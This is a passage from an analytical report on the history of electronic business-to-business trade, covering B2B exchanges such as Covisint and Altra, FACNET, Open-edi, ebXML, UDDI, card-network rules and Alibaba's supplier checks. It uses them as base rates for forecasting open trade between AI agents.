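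In June 2000 PartMiner, an exchange for electronic components, cancelled all 2,200 of its subscriptions and made access free. It then charged only for help finding rare parts, which about 2% of its users needed. Members would evidently pay for help with a difficult search but not for access to a list of sellers.

Consortia had a better start, because their owners could bring their own orders. But the owners were also competitors, and a project that was good for the consortium as a whole could be bad for most of them. Suppose five owners each pay $2 million for a new feature that costs $10 million. The feature saves one owner $8 million and the other four $1 million each. The total saving is $12 million, but four owners lose $1 million each and have reason to vote against the feature.

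The best-known consortium was Covisint. Ford and General Motors formed it in February 2000 by merging their planned exchanges, and DaimlerChrysler, Renault and Nissan joined them. The carmakers hoped to save more than $1,000 per vehicle. In the first half of 2001, Covisint handled transactions worth more than $33 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which puts the combined annual purchases of Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler at $240 billion. Covisint's transactions were therefore about 27% of half a year's purchases. Ford said it had already saved $70 million, more than it had invested.

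However, the carmakers that owned Covisint differed in how readily they switched suppliers for a better price and how much they worked with existing suppliers to improve. A single exchange had to suit both approaches.

By March 2005 Covisint belonged to the software company Compuware and was selling a service for carrying EDI messages. On its page *EDI/Messaging*, Covisint complained that EDI users had to set up a separate connection with every partner, and offered them a single connection instead. It also cited an estimate that the car industry's use of EDI was growing by 20% a year. The exchange had set out to increase competition among suppliers, but it was now doing much the same job as a value-added network (VAN).

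Conflict between the owners may have contributed to this change, but suppliers' dislike of auctions could also explain it. The number of owners might also matter. Booz Allen thought Covisint's five carmakers were more likely to stay committed than the 49 founders of Transora, a packaged-goods consortium that had raised $238 million, but both exchanges ended up providing services to other firms' trade.

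### Exchanges that kept trading

Altra avoided several of these problems. It began in 1996 by selling energy companies software to manage their trades, so it already had customers when it opened its market. By January 2001 it was handling more than $2 billion of transactions a month. It employed a large sales force and worked with two big energy brokers, although many exchanges had hoped to make brokers unnecessary. Altra's chairman, Rusty Braziel, explained that one firm may want to sell 200 units when another wants to buy 300, and someone has to make up the difference. Altra also arranged delivery and settlement.

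The goods it traded also helped. One unit of gas is much like another, its price changes constantly, and energy companies were already used to buying from whoever had gas to sell. The three independents that Hicks considered strongest all dealt in commodities. The third, ChemConnect, traded chemicals and had brought in about 33 industry investors, including BP and Dow. Only Altra claimed to be profitable, and reports differ on when. Hicks gives 1999, but in January 2001 Braziel still expected to break even on cash within weeks.

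Enporion lasted with a different kind of ownership. It opened in 2000 as a purchasing exchange sponsored by the North American utility industry. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *eMarketplaces 2.0*, it built up a large enough membership and then added payment settlement. Its sponsors were also its main buyers, so it didn't have to persuade strangers to place the first orders.

A European survey suggests that these two exchanges were fairly typical of the ones that earned money from trade. In 2003 Andrea Ordanini selected 45 B2B exchanges with offices in more than one EU country and collected data from 32 of them. *What Drives Market Transactions in B2B Exchanges?* (Ordanini 2006) reports how much of their revenue came from transactions rather than from subscriptions, advertising or other services.

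| Feature of the exchange | Share of revenue from transactions | Share for other exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Main customers are not small firms | 46% | 15% |
| Established firms own it, rather than financial investors | 42% | 16% |
| Offers auctions | 42% | 17% |

Exchanges that earned a higher share of their revenue from transactions also tended to have higher total revenue. The exchanges were originally meant to help small firms in fragmented markets find each other, but small firms made poor customers because many lacked the necessary computer systems and preferred long-term relationships with a few suppliers. Ordanini concluded that the exchanges mostly strengthened large buyers that were already strong.

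The sample is small, and the three features probably overlap, since an exchange owned by large manufacturers is likely to serve large buyers and run auctions for them. The survey also left out exchanges that had closed by 2003, so it can't show that these features prevented failure. Among the survivors, most of the paying trade resembled hub-led trade.

### The stock market collapse

Another explanation is that many exchanges were sound businesses that ran out of money. Share prices on the Nasdaq, where many internet companies were listed, peaked in March 2000. By September 2002, companies on the Nasdaq had lost $4.4 trillion in value. Independent exchanges had relied on investors to cover their losses, and investors stopped paying. EDI took roughly 10 to 15 years to reach 0.5% of sales, so an exchange that closed after two or three years may not have had enough time.

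The exchanges' failure rate wasn't unusually high, either. *Lessons of the Last Bubble* points out that only 39% of independent American restaurants in the late 1990s survived for three years. That is a failure rate of 27% a year, not far below the 31% for independent exchanges. The article argues that investors funded too few experiments during the boom, and that after the crash even promising newcomers could not raise money.

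But Day was publicly predicting a shakeout in November 1999, four months before the market peaked, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *New Economy or Old Economy a Shakeout Is a Shakeout*. Day based the prediction on earlier industries, where the number of firms had usually fallen by more than 80% after a rush of new entrants. The United States had 90 television manufacturers in 1951, for example, and about four-fifths of them later disappeared. Those shakeouts took more than ten years on average, whereas the exchanges' shakeout began almost as soon as they opened. The crash is a good explanation for its speed.

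Few firms traded even on exchanges that still had plenty of money, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the lack of trade. Ventro had enough money to lose $400 million. Neoforma raised money from the public and then used it to leave the open exchange business.

Comparing types of owner can't show whether exchanges failed for lack of trade or lack of money, because consortia had both orders from their founders and richer owners. Most plausibly, exchanges grew slowly for the reasons their managers and customers gave, and the crash closed many before they could try something else. The 31% rate therefore suits a period when funding is drying up, and the 12–17% range is a better guide for a longer period.

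### What analysts forecast

Around 2000, analysts expected electronic trade between firms to become enormous. Forrester forecast that B2B commerce on the internet would reach $1.3 trillion in 2003, and Goldman Sachs forecast $1.5 trillion in the United States by 2004.

A rough check against Census Bureau figures suggests that both forecasts were close to the actual total. If e-commerce's share of trade grew at a steady rate between the Bureau's results for 2000 and those for 2010 and 2011, e-commerce made up about 10% of wholesalers' sales and 24% of manufacturers' shipments in 2003. Wholesalers then sold roughly $3 trillion of goods a year and manufacturers shipped roughly $4 trillion, so electronic trade was about $1.3 trillion. The same method gives about $1.5 trillion for 2004. These are estimates, but an error of 10% or 20% wouldn't change the conclusion.

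The forecasts were much less accurate about how firms would trade. The Census Bureau's total includes EDI, which still carried most of both sectors' e-commerce in 2000. If EDI's share of each sector's e-commerce was the same in 2003, trade by all other electronic means came to less than $0.4 trillion.

| Forecast | Estimated total, including EDI | Estimated total without EDI |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester: $1.3 trillion in 2003 | $1.3 trillion | Under $0.4 trillion |
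| Goldman Sachs: $1.5 trillion in 2004 | $1.5 trillion | About $0.4 trillion |

Even the smaller figures include orders by email and through sellers' own websites, so trade through exchanges was lower still. No official series measured exchange trade separately. Covisint was handling $66 billion a year at its early 2001 pace, and Altra $24 billion. Together they equal about 7% of the estimated electronic total for 2003, but Covisint's transactions were largely between carmakers and their suppliers.

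Gartner went further, according to Luomakoski, forecasting that B2B marketplaces would handle $8.5 trillion by 2005, more than US manufacturers and wholesalers together sold by all methods. Strategy Analytics expected all global B2B transactions to reach only $2.02 trillion in 2006, less than a quarter of Gartner's figure. A forecaster reading both at the time should have concluded that nobody could reliably predict the size of the market.

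Forecasts of how many exchanges would survive were too pessimistic. In August 2001, analysts expected the number to fall from 1,000 or more to a few hundred within the year, but about 700 remained the following July. These analysts and those who overestimated trade through exchanges both seem to have expected change to come faster than it did.

In 2000, even a good estimate of total electronic trade would have told an investor almost nothing about whether strangers would meet on exchanges.

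### Base rates by type of ownership

Several studies suggest that exchanges did better when established firms backed them. Roth, Rosenzweig and Laseter (2011) analysed 854 B2B marketplaces and found that consortium ownership improved survival, except for the consortia that moved first. In *After the Bubble*, Wheatley and Buhr (2005) predicted that the surviving farm marketplaces would be those with strong historical links to their industry or ties to major buyers, and the outcomes broadly supported this prediction. A similarly titled lecture, *After the bubble* (2005), reports that in the dairy industry, for example, large buyers owned the internet market that survived.

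The counts from Montealegre and colleagues show the same pattern, but less clearly. Of 21 food and farm sites backed by a consortium or a large established firm, 13 survived (62%), compared with 58 of the 107 others (54%). With so few backed sites, chance could easily explain the gap. Sites that favoured either buyers or sellers survived more often (31 of 46, or 67%) than neutral ones (40 of 82, or 49%), although the researchers had expected neutrality to help.

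| Base rate | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independents surviving 27 months | 43 of every 100 | Covers eight industries during a crash |
| German independents surviving four years | 7 of 14 | Very few exchanges |
| Food and farm sites with consortium or large-firm backing that survived | 13 of 21 | Combines two kinds of owner |
| Other food and farm sites that survived | 58 of 107 | Includes some that weren't independent |
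| Marketplaces of all types active in September 2004 | 55 of every 100 | May include firms that had stopped running a market |
| Exchanges known to have handled 1% of US B2B e-commerce | 2 of about 1,800 | Most published no figures |

Private networks have no row because none of the studies reports their survival separately.

The last row uses a threshold of about $10 billion a year, or 1% of the roughly $1 trillion in US B2B e-commerce in 2000. The two exchanges in that row are Covisint and Altra. Altra reached that size within five years of its start, much faster than EDI did, so an exchange could grow quickly in the right market. But its total may include the same gas each time someone resold it, and many energy traders already knew each other. Neither exchange is a confirmed case of strangers trading at the scale the forecast question requires.

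## Checking the attempts at electronic trade without prior agreements

Many B2B exchanges closed because they couldn't earn enough in fees. Governments, standards bodies and software companies also tried to help strangers trade by computer, through projects that didn't depend on charging a fee for every sale. Four of these projects aimed to let firms trade without negotiating a trading partner agreement with each new partner, which makes them the closest precedents for open trade between AI agents. None became a common way for strangers to trade, but only some of the reasons they failed to catch on would also apply to agents.

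### FACNET

In the early 1990s, US defense offices posted requests for purchases under $25,000 only on physical bulletin boards, at as many as 1,400 sites, and small firms often had to pay someone to check them. In October 1994 Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which ordered the government to create the Federal Acquisition Computer Network (FACNET). GAO, Congress's auditor, gives the fullest account of the result in *Acquisition Reform* (1997).

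FACNET was mainly for purchases between $2,500 and $100,000. The government wanted to present a "single face to industry", meaning that a supplier would register once in a central database and could then sell to any federal office through one system.

An office that needed 20 desk lamps, for example, would enter a request for quotations in its purchasing software. FACNET translated the request into an X12 message and passed it to value-added networks (VANs), which delivered it to the suppliers that subscribed to them. Quotes came back by the same route. The office then picked a winner, sent it a purchase order and announced the result to the other suppliers.

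FACNET was hub-led trade, because one large buyer set the terms. But hubs normally used EDI with suppliers they had already chosen, while federal offices sent requests to many firms at once and often knew nothing about those that replied.

The law set a target of making 75% of eligible contracts through FACNET by 2000. In 1995 agencies reported 113,000 FACNET purchases, but only about a quarter were in the intended price range. That quarter made up less than 2% of the roughly 2 million federal purchases in that range. The Department of Defense (DOD), which made 97% of all FACNET purchases, later found that its counts had included duplicates, so FACNET's true share of federal purchases was probably even lower.

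Much of the money also went to suppliers that already had government contracts. DOD didn't report the value of its orders, but most of the other agencies did, and their orders totaled $131 million in 1995. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for $119 million of that, and 1,635 of its 1,667 orders were for deliveries under existing contracts.

Registration was slow until the government made it compulsory. The figures below come, in order, from the DOD Inspector General's internal audit *DOD Implementation of Electronic Commerce in Contracting for Small Purchases* (1996), GAO, the DOD Inspector General's *Federal Acquisition Computer Network Central Contractor Registration (CCR) Program* (1997), and Murray's *DOD sees registry as EC aid* (1999).

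| Date | Contractors registered | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 1,500 | 200,000 (DOD only) | 0.8% |
| October 1996 | 4,000 | 300,000 | 1.3% |
| August 1997 | 13,236 | 400,000 | 3.3% |
| August 1999 | 162,000 | 300,000 | 54% |

The number of registered suppliers roughly tripled in the ten months after October 1996, when they could first register free on the web. It then grew twelvefold in two years, largely because DOD refused to award contracts to unregistered firms from June 1998. Murray reports that use of FACNET itself declined while the database grew. Hubs that required EDI had likewise found it easier to get trading partners to sign up than to exchange messages.

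### Why buyers and suppliers avoided FACNET

The network was unreliable. Users filed 2,163 fault reports between mid-June and mid-November 1995, about 14 a day. At one Army command, some requests reached suppliers two weeks late, and suppliers began faxing their quotes as well as sending them through FACNET. The DOD Inspector General found no adequate record of each message's path. This made it hard for staff to trace lost quotes and left it unclear who was liable for them, which a trading partner agreement would normally have settled.

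Joining was also expensive. Suppliers told the auditors that they often needed to spend $2,150 to $6,000 on equipment, software, copies of the standards and VAN services. At a 10% profit margin, a supplier had to win $21,500 of extra business to recover even the lower amount. Three-quarters of FACNET purchases were worth $2,500 or less, so a supplier needed at least nine typical orders to break even. Suppliers sent 4.6 quotes for every purchase order in 1995, which suggests that winning nine orders took about 40 quotes.

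A supplier that didn't join FACNET lost very little, since federal offices still made more than 98% of purchases in its price range by other means. The government had told its offices to use the network, but suppliers could still sell to them in other ways, so the government's size as a buyer gave it little power to make suppliers join.

Buyers found that FACNET made more work for them. The Army's Missile Command compared 179 FACNET purchases with 179 similar ones made in the usual way. Purchases between $2,501 and $25,000 took an average of more than seven days through FACNET, compared with three days the usual way. The Department of the Interior got comparable results at five offices. According to GAO, part of the extra work was telephoning and faxing suppliers to confirm that a quote had arrived, answer questions, or find out what a firm and its products could do.

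Some purchases did not suit any national network. In GAO's *Classes of Contracts Not Suitable for the Federal Acquisition Computer Network* (1997), officials cited weed control, which needs a local firm that can look at the site before bidding. Other purchases involved specifications too long to send as EDI messages, or information too sensitive to send at all.

### What replaced it

Congress repealed the FACNET requirement in November 1997. The government later split the network's work between several simpler tools. A website called FedBizOpps took over announcing to suppliers what the government wanted to buy, and Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 97–26* (2001) made it the single place for notices of purchases over $25,000. For small purchases, federal staff increasingly used payment cards. They made more than 4 million card purchases in 1995, averaging about $400, although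 most were too small for FACNET's intended range.

NASA had tried posting contract notices on the web earlier. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1999) called the service simple and effective, and by July 1998 more than 7,100 subscribers were receiving its emails. The service made it easier for firms to learn about contracts, but the number of offers and awards to small businesses didn't change significantly.

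### Open-edi: a shared script for each kind of deal

Unlike FACNET, which served a single buyer, the Open-edi reference model was for firms and public bodies of every kind. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC first published it in 1997, aiming to remove the cost of separate agreements between partners. According to ISO/IEC's *Open-edi reference model* (2004), that cost had largely confined EDI to long-term partnerships.

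Under Open-edi, each kind of deal would have a public "business scenario". A scenario for buying spare parts might define the roles of buyer and seller, the messages each may send, what the messages mean and the obligations they create. If two companies had software that followed the scenario, the only thing they would need to agree on before trading was to use that scenario.

For this to work, industries had to write the scenarios, software companies had to support them, and firms had to install the software while few of their partners could use it. If 10% of buyers and 10% of suppliers independently adopt a scenario, only 1% of buyer-supplier pairs can trade with it. Early adopters would therefore have gained little, like the first members of an exchange.

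A firm couldn't install Open-edi directly, because the standard is a framework for writing other standards and, according to its text, "not an implementation specification". Nobody seems to have published a count of firms that traded under it. A review that ended in February 2026 confirmed the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Open-edi reference model* (2010), but a standards body can keep a document in force even if nobody uses it.

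Open-edi also left a legal gap, so strangers might still need a contract. BSI's *Operational aspects of open-edi for implementation* acknowledges that the parties' legal duties and liabilities may still depend on local law or on a legal agreement between them.

### ebXML: agreements that software can draft

ebXML, a family of standards from the United Nations' trade-standards body and the industry consortium OASIS, kept agreements between pairs of firms but aimed to make them cheap. Its first specification for partner agreements appeared in May 2001. Each firm writes a machine-readable profile that lists the business processes it supports, its ways of sending messages and its security requirements. Software then compares two profiles. W3C's *Trading Partner Profile* (2001) describes the resulting agreement as whatever the profiles have in common, plus the results of negotiating any settings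 that can vary.

Suppose ABC can send messages by method A or B, and XYZ can receive them by B or C, so the agreement specifies B. If ABC wants a reply within two hours and XYZ's profile allows anything from one hour to a day, they can settle on two hours. If the profiles have no method in common, the firms can't connect until one of them changes its system.

The designers assumed that firms would publish accurate profiles and let software do most of the matching. When OASIS approved version 2.0 in December 2002, an analyst quoted by Cover Pages (2002) predicted that it would eliminate the high cost of connecting new partners. But at least one product used the agreements only to configure messaging. Software AG's *About Collaboration Protocol Agreements (CPA)* explains that users are expected to create the agreement by some other means, such as an editing program.

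OASIS's *Deployment Profile Template v1.1* adds that using these agreements always requires some standardisation within a trading community. It has a section on hub-and-spoke arrangements and another on matters the agreements don't cover. So firms still had to coordinate before their software could match profiles, and a large hub was well placed to organise that.

OASIS published version 3.0 of the standard in 2020, so it has lasted, but there is no good count of its users or of how many were strangers to each other before using it. Strangers probably gained little from it, because the agreements cover technical capabilities but not whether a firm pays its bills or who bears the cost of a faulty part.

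### UDDI: a public directory for software

Before two strangers can use a shared script or a drafted agreement, one of them has to find the other. In 2000, Microsoft, IBM and the software company Ariba started Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a project to help firms do this. Its public registry listed web services, which are functions that one firm's software can call on another firm's computer over the internet.

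*The Evolution of UDDI*, a white paper from the project, compares the registry to a telephone directory. "White pages" gave a company's contact details, "yellow pages" sorted companies by category, and "green pages" explained how to connect to their services. A retailer's programmer could look under freight, find a haulier that offered quotes online and write software to request them. IBM, Microsoft, SAP and the Japanese company NTT Com each ran a copy of the registry.

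The UDDI project depended on firms listing their services, keeping the entries accurate and being willing to rely on unknown companies they found there. Some insiders had doubts from the start. Toufic Boubez, who co-wrote the specification, called the registry essential to the future of computing in eWeek's *Web services registry open for business*. But he also told eWeek that UDDI's "true value" would come when industry groups ran private registries for selected partners.

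Anyone could publish an entry in the UDDI public registry, and nobody checked the entries for quality. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on a company blog, attributes this to a lack of direct funding and calls it a tragedy of the commons. Everyone would have benefited from a reliable directory, but no one had enough reason to pay for the checking. Today's agent registries also face the cost of checking entries.

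The operators closed the registry on 12 January 2006. They told the standard's committee that the registry had achieved its goals, according to OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*. IBM described it as useful for testing and as a proof of concept, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*. Those are much smaller goals than providing a directory for the world's businesses, and the companies had an obvious reason to present the closure as a success.

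No figures are available for how many firms found a new partner through the UDDI registry. In one documented use, Microsoft's server software looked up the addresses of Microsoft's own services there. Tonkin (2005) reports in *UDDI and IESR* that UDDI's complexity had kept uptake low outside the companies that backed it, and that businesses were by then starting to use the standard to manage their internal services.

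### Technical failure or lack of demand

FACNET lost messages and UDDI was hard to use, so low use alone doesn't prove that firms had no interest in trading with strangers. Many suppliers were clearly interested, since they sent nearly half a million quotes through FACNET in 1995, an average of more than four per request. However, over 40% of the Army offices in one survey had too few suppliers taking part. *Analysis of Small Businesses' Perspective on the Electronic Data Interchange Acquisition Reform* (Hagen, 1997) also found that most small businesses were willing to use EDI, although they considered FACNET too difficult and expensive.

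Buyers seem to have been much less keen. A supplier earns extra income from a new customer, but a buyer who switches to a new supplier gets only a slightly lower price and has to find out whether the firm is any good. A 3% saving on a $5,000 purchase is $150, which a few hours of staff time would use up.

Federal offices could make the same technology work when they already knew their suppliers. In 1995 three federal agencies sent about 840,000 delivery orders by EDI outside FACNET, mostly routine orders under existing contracts. That is about 30 times the number of FACNET purchases in the intended price range. The comparison isn't entirely fair to FACNET, because sending a request to hundreds of firms and collecting their quotes is technically harder than sending an order to one.

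DOD redesigned FACNET in November 1996 and soon told GAO that the system no longer had operational problems. If unreliability had been the main obstacle, use should have recovered, but it was lower in the first half of 1997 than a year earlier. This is only moderate evidence that something else was the main obstacle, because DOD had also stopped counting duplicates, the web was drawing users away, and suppliers who had lost bids might have needed longer to return.

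### Badly run or badly conceived?

A project that failed because it was badly run is only weak evidence against open commerce between AI agents, since someone else could run a similar one well. The evidence is much stronger if the project failed because its basic idea was wrong.

FACNET was both poorly managed and flawed in concept. Officials at 14 of the 18 agencies GAO contacted considered poor engineering and operational management a great obstacle, and the government certified some offices that couldn't send or receive FACNET messages. But the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who led the programme, came to believe that its concept was unsound and that better management wouldn't save it. The Administrator was responsible for the management, and so had some reason to blame the concept, and not all senior purchasing officials agreed. Still, the Missile Command's results support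 the Administrator's view, because buyers would have had to investigate unfamiliar suppliers even if the network had been perfectly reliable.

The idea worked in at least one case. The DOD Inspector General reported that a temporary office in Hungary successfully used electronic purchasing to find American suppliers for troops in Bosnia. An office far from home with urgent needs had more to gain from a wide search than one with good suppliers nearby.

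UDDI's entries went unchecked mainly because of poor management, and a paid operator could have verified them. Firms' preference for private registries is harder to blame on management, since it suggests they wanted a directory of partners they had already approved. Open-edi and ebXML were flawed in conception, because both treated the difficulty of reaching an agreement as mostly a matter of formats and procedures and left open who would bear the loss when a stranger didn't meet its obligations.

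In this record, that flaw and the work of checking strangers apply most directly to agents. The price of joining FACNET and the trouble of programming each connection are much less relevant, because they depended on the technology of the time.

### A base rate from four attempts

| Attempt | Aim | Years | Highest recorded use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACNET | Let any supplier quote for federal purchases through one system | 1994–1997, when Congress dropped the requirement | Under 2% of purchases in its price range (1995) | Websites and payment cards took over much of its work |
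| Open-edi | Replace agreements between pairs of firms with public scenarios | 1997 to now | No count | Still a standard, with no sign of wide use |
| ebXML partner agreements | Let software work out how two firms will connect | 2001 to now | No count | Still maintained, but covers technical matters only |
| Public UDDI registry | Let firms find and connect to unknown firms' services | 2000–2006 | No count | Operators closed it |

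None of the four attempts became a common way for strangers to trade, so the base rate is 0 of 4. Excluding FACNET, which was hub-led, it is 0 of 3. Those three come closest to trade without a scheme, because no operator decided who could trade or covered traders' losses.

Three or four attempts are too few to support a precise probability. If half of all such attempts succeeded, four in a row would still fail one time in sixteen. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the estimated success rate from 0 of 4 to 1 of 6, or about 17%, and from 0 of 3 to 1 of 5, or 20%.

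Even those figures depend on counting the attempts as separate trials, although they all began within seven years and OASIS worked on both ebXML and UDDI. FACNET's is the only failure shown by a count of purchases. Open-edi arguably doesn't belong in the list, since it was never a system that firms could use. This base rate should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate for trade without a scheme, but by less than a record with dozens of cases would.

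## Checking the networks on which strangers did come to trade

Payment cards helped make it ordinary for people to buy from unfamiliar shops, and the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com did the same for firms buying equipment from Chinese factories they have never visited. A forecaster who studied only FACNET, UDDI and the exchanges that closed would miss these cases and conclude that a common system almost never brings strangers together. Peppol, a network for electronic invoices, has connected millions of firms under common rules, although most of the invoices pass between firms that already do business with each other.

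### How card rules bind both sides

Suppose ABC uses a company card to buy $500 of parts from XYZ, a supplier it found that morning. ABC has a contract with the bank that issued its card (the issuer), and XYZ has one with the bank that processes its card sales (the acquirer). Both banks hold licences from the card network that require them to follow its rules.

Mastercard (2026) requires an acquirer to check that a shop is a genuine business before signing it up. The written contract between them must include the substance of Mastercard's rules on accepting cards. If the shop breaks those rules, the acquirer is responsible to Mastercard and the other banks. Visa has a similar arrangement: it sets rules for issuers, acquirers and shops, and each shop's contract with its acquirer contains further terms.

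The rules also settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong. If XYZ never sends the parts, the dispute usually goes like this:

1. ABC complains to its issuer, which checks that the complaint fits one of the grounds the network allows.
2. The issuer takes the $500 back from XYZ's acquirer through the network. This reversal is called a chargeback.
3. The acquirer takes the $500 from XYZ.
4. XYZ can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as a delivery receipt. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

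If XYZ has gone out of business, its acquirer bears the loss. Mastercard lets acquirers hold back some of a shop's takings in case this happens. If ABC fails to pay its card bill, the issuer normally bears the loss and XYZ keeps its money. A chargeback returns at most the price, so ABC can't use one to recover the cost of a stopped production line.

An acquirer that earns $2.50 on each $500 sale needs 200 good sales to make up for one such loss, so it has a strong reason to be careful about which shops it admits. The risk is greater when a shop takes payment long before it delivers. Acquirers need Mastercard's consent before they take on new airlines, travel agencies and some other businesses of this kind. Many orders between firms also take a long time to deliver, and acquirers might be just as wary of those.

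Mastercard can fine a bank up to $25,000 for a first breach in Mastercard's most serious category, and up to $100,000 for each breach after the third within a year. It can also expel a bank, and in some cases, such as insolvency, it can do so without notice. An expelled bank must help its shops move to another acquirer if they want to keep taking cards.

Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Visa steps in when a shop's rate of fraud and disputes exceeds 1.5%, but an acquirer's limits start at 0.5%. If a third of an acquirer's sales came from shops at 1.5% and the rest had no fraud or disputes, the acquirer would be at the 0.5% limit. It therefore has to correct or drop bad shops while they are still a small part of its business.

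### How long cards took

Diners Club launched the first general-purpose card in 1950, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Money*. The company signed up 14 New York restaurants and gave cards to selected people. A year later, 42,000 members could use the card at 330 restaurants, hotels and nightclubs, which paid Diners Club an average of 7% of each bill. B2B exchanges struggled to charge sellers 2% to 5%. Restaurants could probably afford more because they keep more of the price of an extra meal than a distributor keeps of an extra order.

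Bank of America faced the same difficulty as the exchanges, because shops wouldn't accept a card that nobody carried. In 1958 it mailed its new BankAmericard to 60,000 customers around Fresno, California. About 300 shops had signed up at the start, and another 800 joined within five months. But fraud was widespread, and five times as many customers fell behind on payments as the bank expected. The programme lost $52.6 million in 1960 and made its first operating profit in 1961.

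The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Practices of the Consumer Credit Industry* (2006) shows how slowly bank cards spread among American families.

| Year | Years after 1950 | Shops accepting BankAmericard (Visa from 1976) | Families with a bank-type card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 9 | 25,000 | No figure |
| 1966 | 16 | 61,000 | No figure |
| 1970 | 20 | 565,000 | 16% |
| 1983 | 33 | No figure | 43% |
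| 1989 | 39 | No figure | 56% |
| 1991 | 41 | Over 2.5 million | No figure |

The number of shops accepting Bank of America's card grew by about 14% a year from 1959 to 1966, and by about 74% a year over the next four years. Growth sped up when the bank began licensing the card to other banks in 1966. Many large banks didn't want to promote a competitor's brand, so they joined Interbank, a network owned by its members that later became Mastercard. In 1970 Bank of America's licensees rebelled, and it gave them joint ownership of its card network too.

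The carmakers behind Covisint had disagreed about how to treat suppliers. The banks needed to agree only on a brand, technical standards and how to settle payments, and they kept competing for customers.

Banks kept losing money while they learned to run the cards. Their credit losses in 1970 were $514 million, or 3.4% of what cardholders owed, partly because they had mailed cards to people they had barely checked. In 1973 Visa's predecessor introduced a computer system that cut the average approval time for a purchase from four minutes to about 40 seconds. The system cost about $35 million and prevented an estimated $110 million in fraud in its first year. The network was already 15 years old in 1973, so its backers had to tolerate losses for a long time before they had good controls.

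EDI took roughly 10 to 15 years to carry 0.5% of sales. For comparison, we can estimate when cards reached 0.5% of consumer spending. In 1982, cards accounted for $181 billion of the $4.0 trillion Americans spent, or 4.5%. Around 1960, Diners Club and American Express together handled about $1 billion, roughly 0.04% of consumer spending. If the share grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it passed 0.5% in about 1971. Counting the smaller cards of 1960 would make the date slightly earlier, so cards took about 20 years.

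Most early cards never got that far. PYMNTS names seven general-purpose cards that started before 1958, and only Diners Club was still an independent company at the end of the decade. About 100 banks, mostly small and suburban, also issued "shopper" cards for use in local stores. Only 27 of those cards were left by 1957, mainly because the banks had trouble signing up shops.

### Alibaba's checks and guarantees

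Alibaba.com began in 1999 as an online "yellow book" in which foreign buyers could look up Chinese manufacturers, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). It was similar to UDDI's yellow pages, but Alibaba sold memberships to suppliers, which gave it income from the directory and a reason to maintain it.

Suppliers that wanted "Gold Supplier" status had to pay a fee and pass an identity check by an outside company that Alibaba appointed. *The real Alibaba fraud*, an article on a quality-inspection website, took this to mean that nobody had checked the other suppliers.

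In February 2011 Alibaba disclosed that 2,326 Gold Suppliers had defrauded buyers over two years. Nearly 100 Alibaba employees had helped them, according to Fortune's *Why Alibaba's CEO had to go* (2011). Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Hit by Fraud Scandal* describes how the suppliers offered popular electronics at very low prices, with small minimum orders and less secure payment methods. Alibaba closed their accounts and punished about 100 sales representatives. Its chief executive and chief operating officer resigned, although the company said neither had taken part.

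The fraud exposed two weaknesses in the badge. It certified who a supplier was, but not that the supplier would deliver the goods. Alibaba also earned a fee from each supplier it approved, while buyers bore much of the risk of fraud. A card acquirer earns fees from shops too, but it has to cover the chargebacks if a shop disappears.

Escrow gives buyers more protection because a third party holds their payment and releases it to the supplier only after the goods arrive. Alibaba's affiliate Alipay started in the early 2000s as an escrow service for shoppers on Taobao. In 2011 Alibaba introduced the Assurance Plus programme on AliExpress, its site for smaller orders, to make buying there safer, according to its *Annual Report 2011*.

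With escrow, a manufacturer may have to spend $40,000 on materials for a $50,000 order before it receives any money. An order guarantee can avoid this, because the supplier may be paid earlier and the guarantor repays the buyer if the supplier defaults. In May 2015 Alibaba launched a guarantee called Trade Assurance, which Alibaba Group's *Alibaba.com Helps SMEs Build Trust in Cross-Border Trade with Trade Assurance* (2015) describes as free. Trade Assurance used each supplier's past performance and trading history on the site to decide how to protect that supplier's buyers.

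Trade Assurance covers late delivery and goods of the wrong quality. China Daily (2016) reports that officials from the Indian group Tata bought equipment from a firm called Xiamen Brandnew after seeing the merits of the programme. Alibaba could offer such a guarantee partly because it had 16 years of records on its suppliers, while a new marketplace would have had to guess which suppliers were likely to fail.

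Trade on Alibaba.com grew sevenfold in five years to $50 billion in 2023, and the company expected $60 billion in 2024, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Alibaba expects to grow B2B GMV in 2024* (2024). Sevenfold growth implies that trade was about $7 billion in 2018. Growth exceeded 20% in each of the two quarters before November 2026, according to DoNews' *阿里国际站的下一站，不只是卖货* (2026). If trade reached $60 billion in 2024 and then grew 20% a year, it is now about $86 billion a year.

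That is close to the forecast question's current threshold of about $88 billion. But the question concerns sales by American firms, while most of these sellers are Chinese, and some of the total is repeat business between firms that have known each other for years. The total is still the best evidence that firms will buy from strangers on a large scale when a platform checks the sellers and guarantees orders.

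Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 240,000 paying members and 47 million buyers, but the buyers include firms that only looked for suppliers. Alibaba now sells Trade Assurance to suppliers as an extra service. It also offers AI tools called Accio that help firms find suppliers and run their businesses, and DoNews reports 100,000 paying business users. Neither source gives the number of purchases that Accio makes without a person's approval. Future trade figures may be harder to compare, because Alibaba merged Alibaba.com with its Chinese wholesale business, 1688, in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Merges 1688, Alibaba.Com Into Global Wholesale Business* (2026).

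### Peppol's four corners

Peppol (Pan-European Public Procurement Online) began in 2008 as a European project to help firms deal electronically with public bodies in other countries. It now also carries documents between firms. OpenPeppol, the association that maintains its standards, has members in 42 countries, according to VATupdate's *What is PEPPOL and OpenPEPPOL?* (2023).

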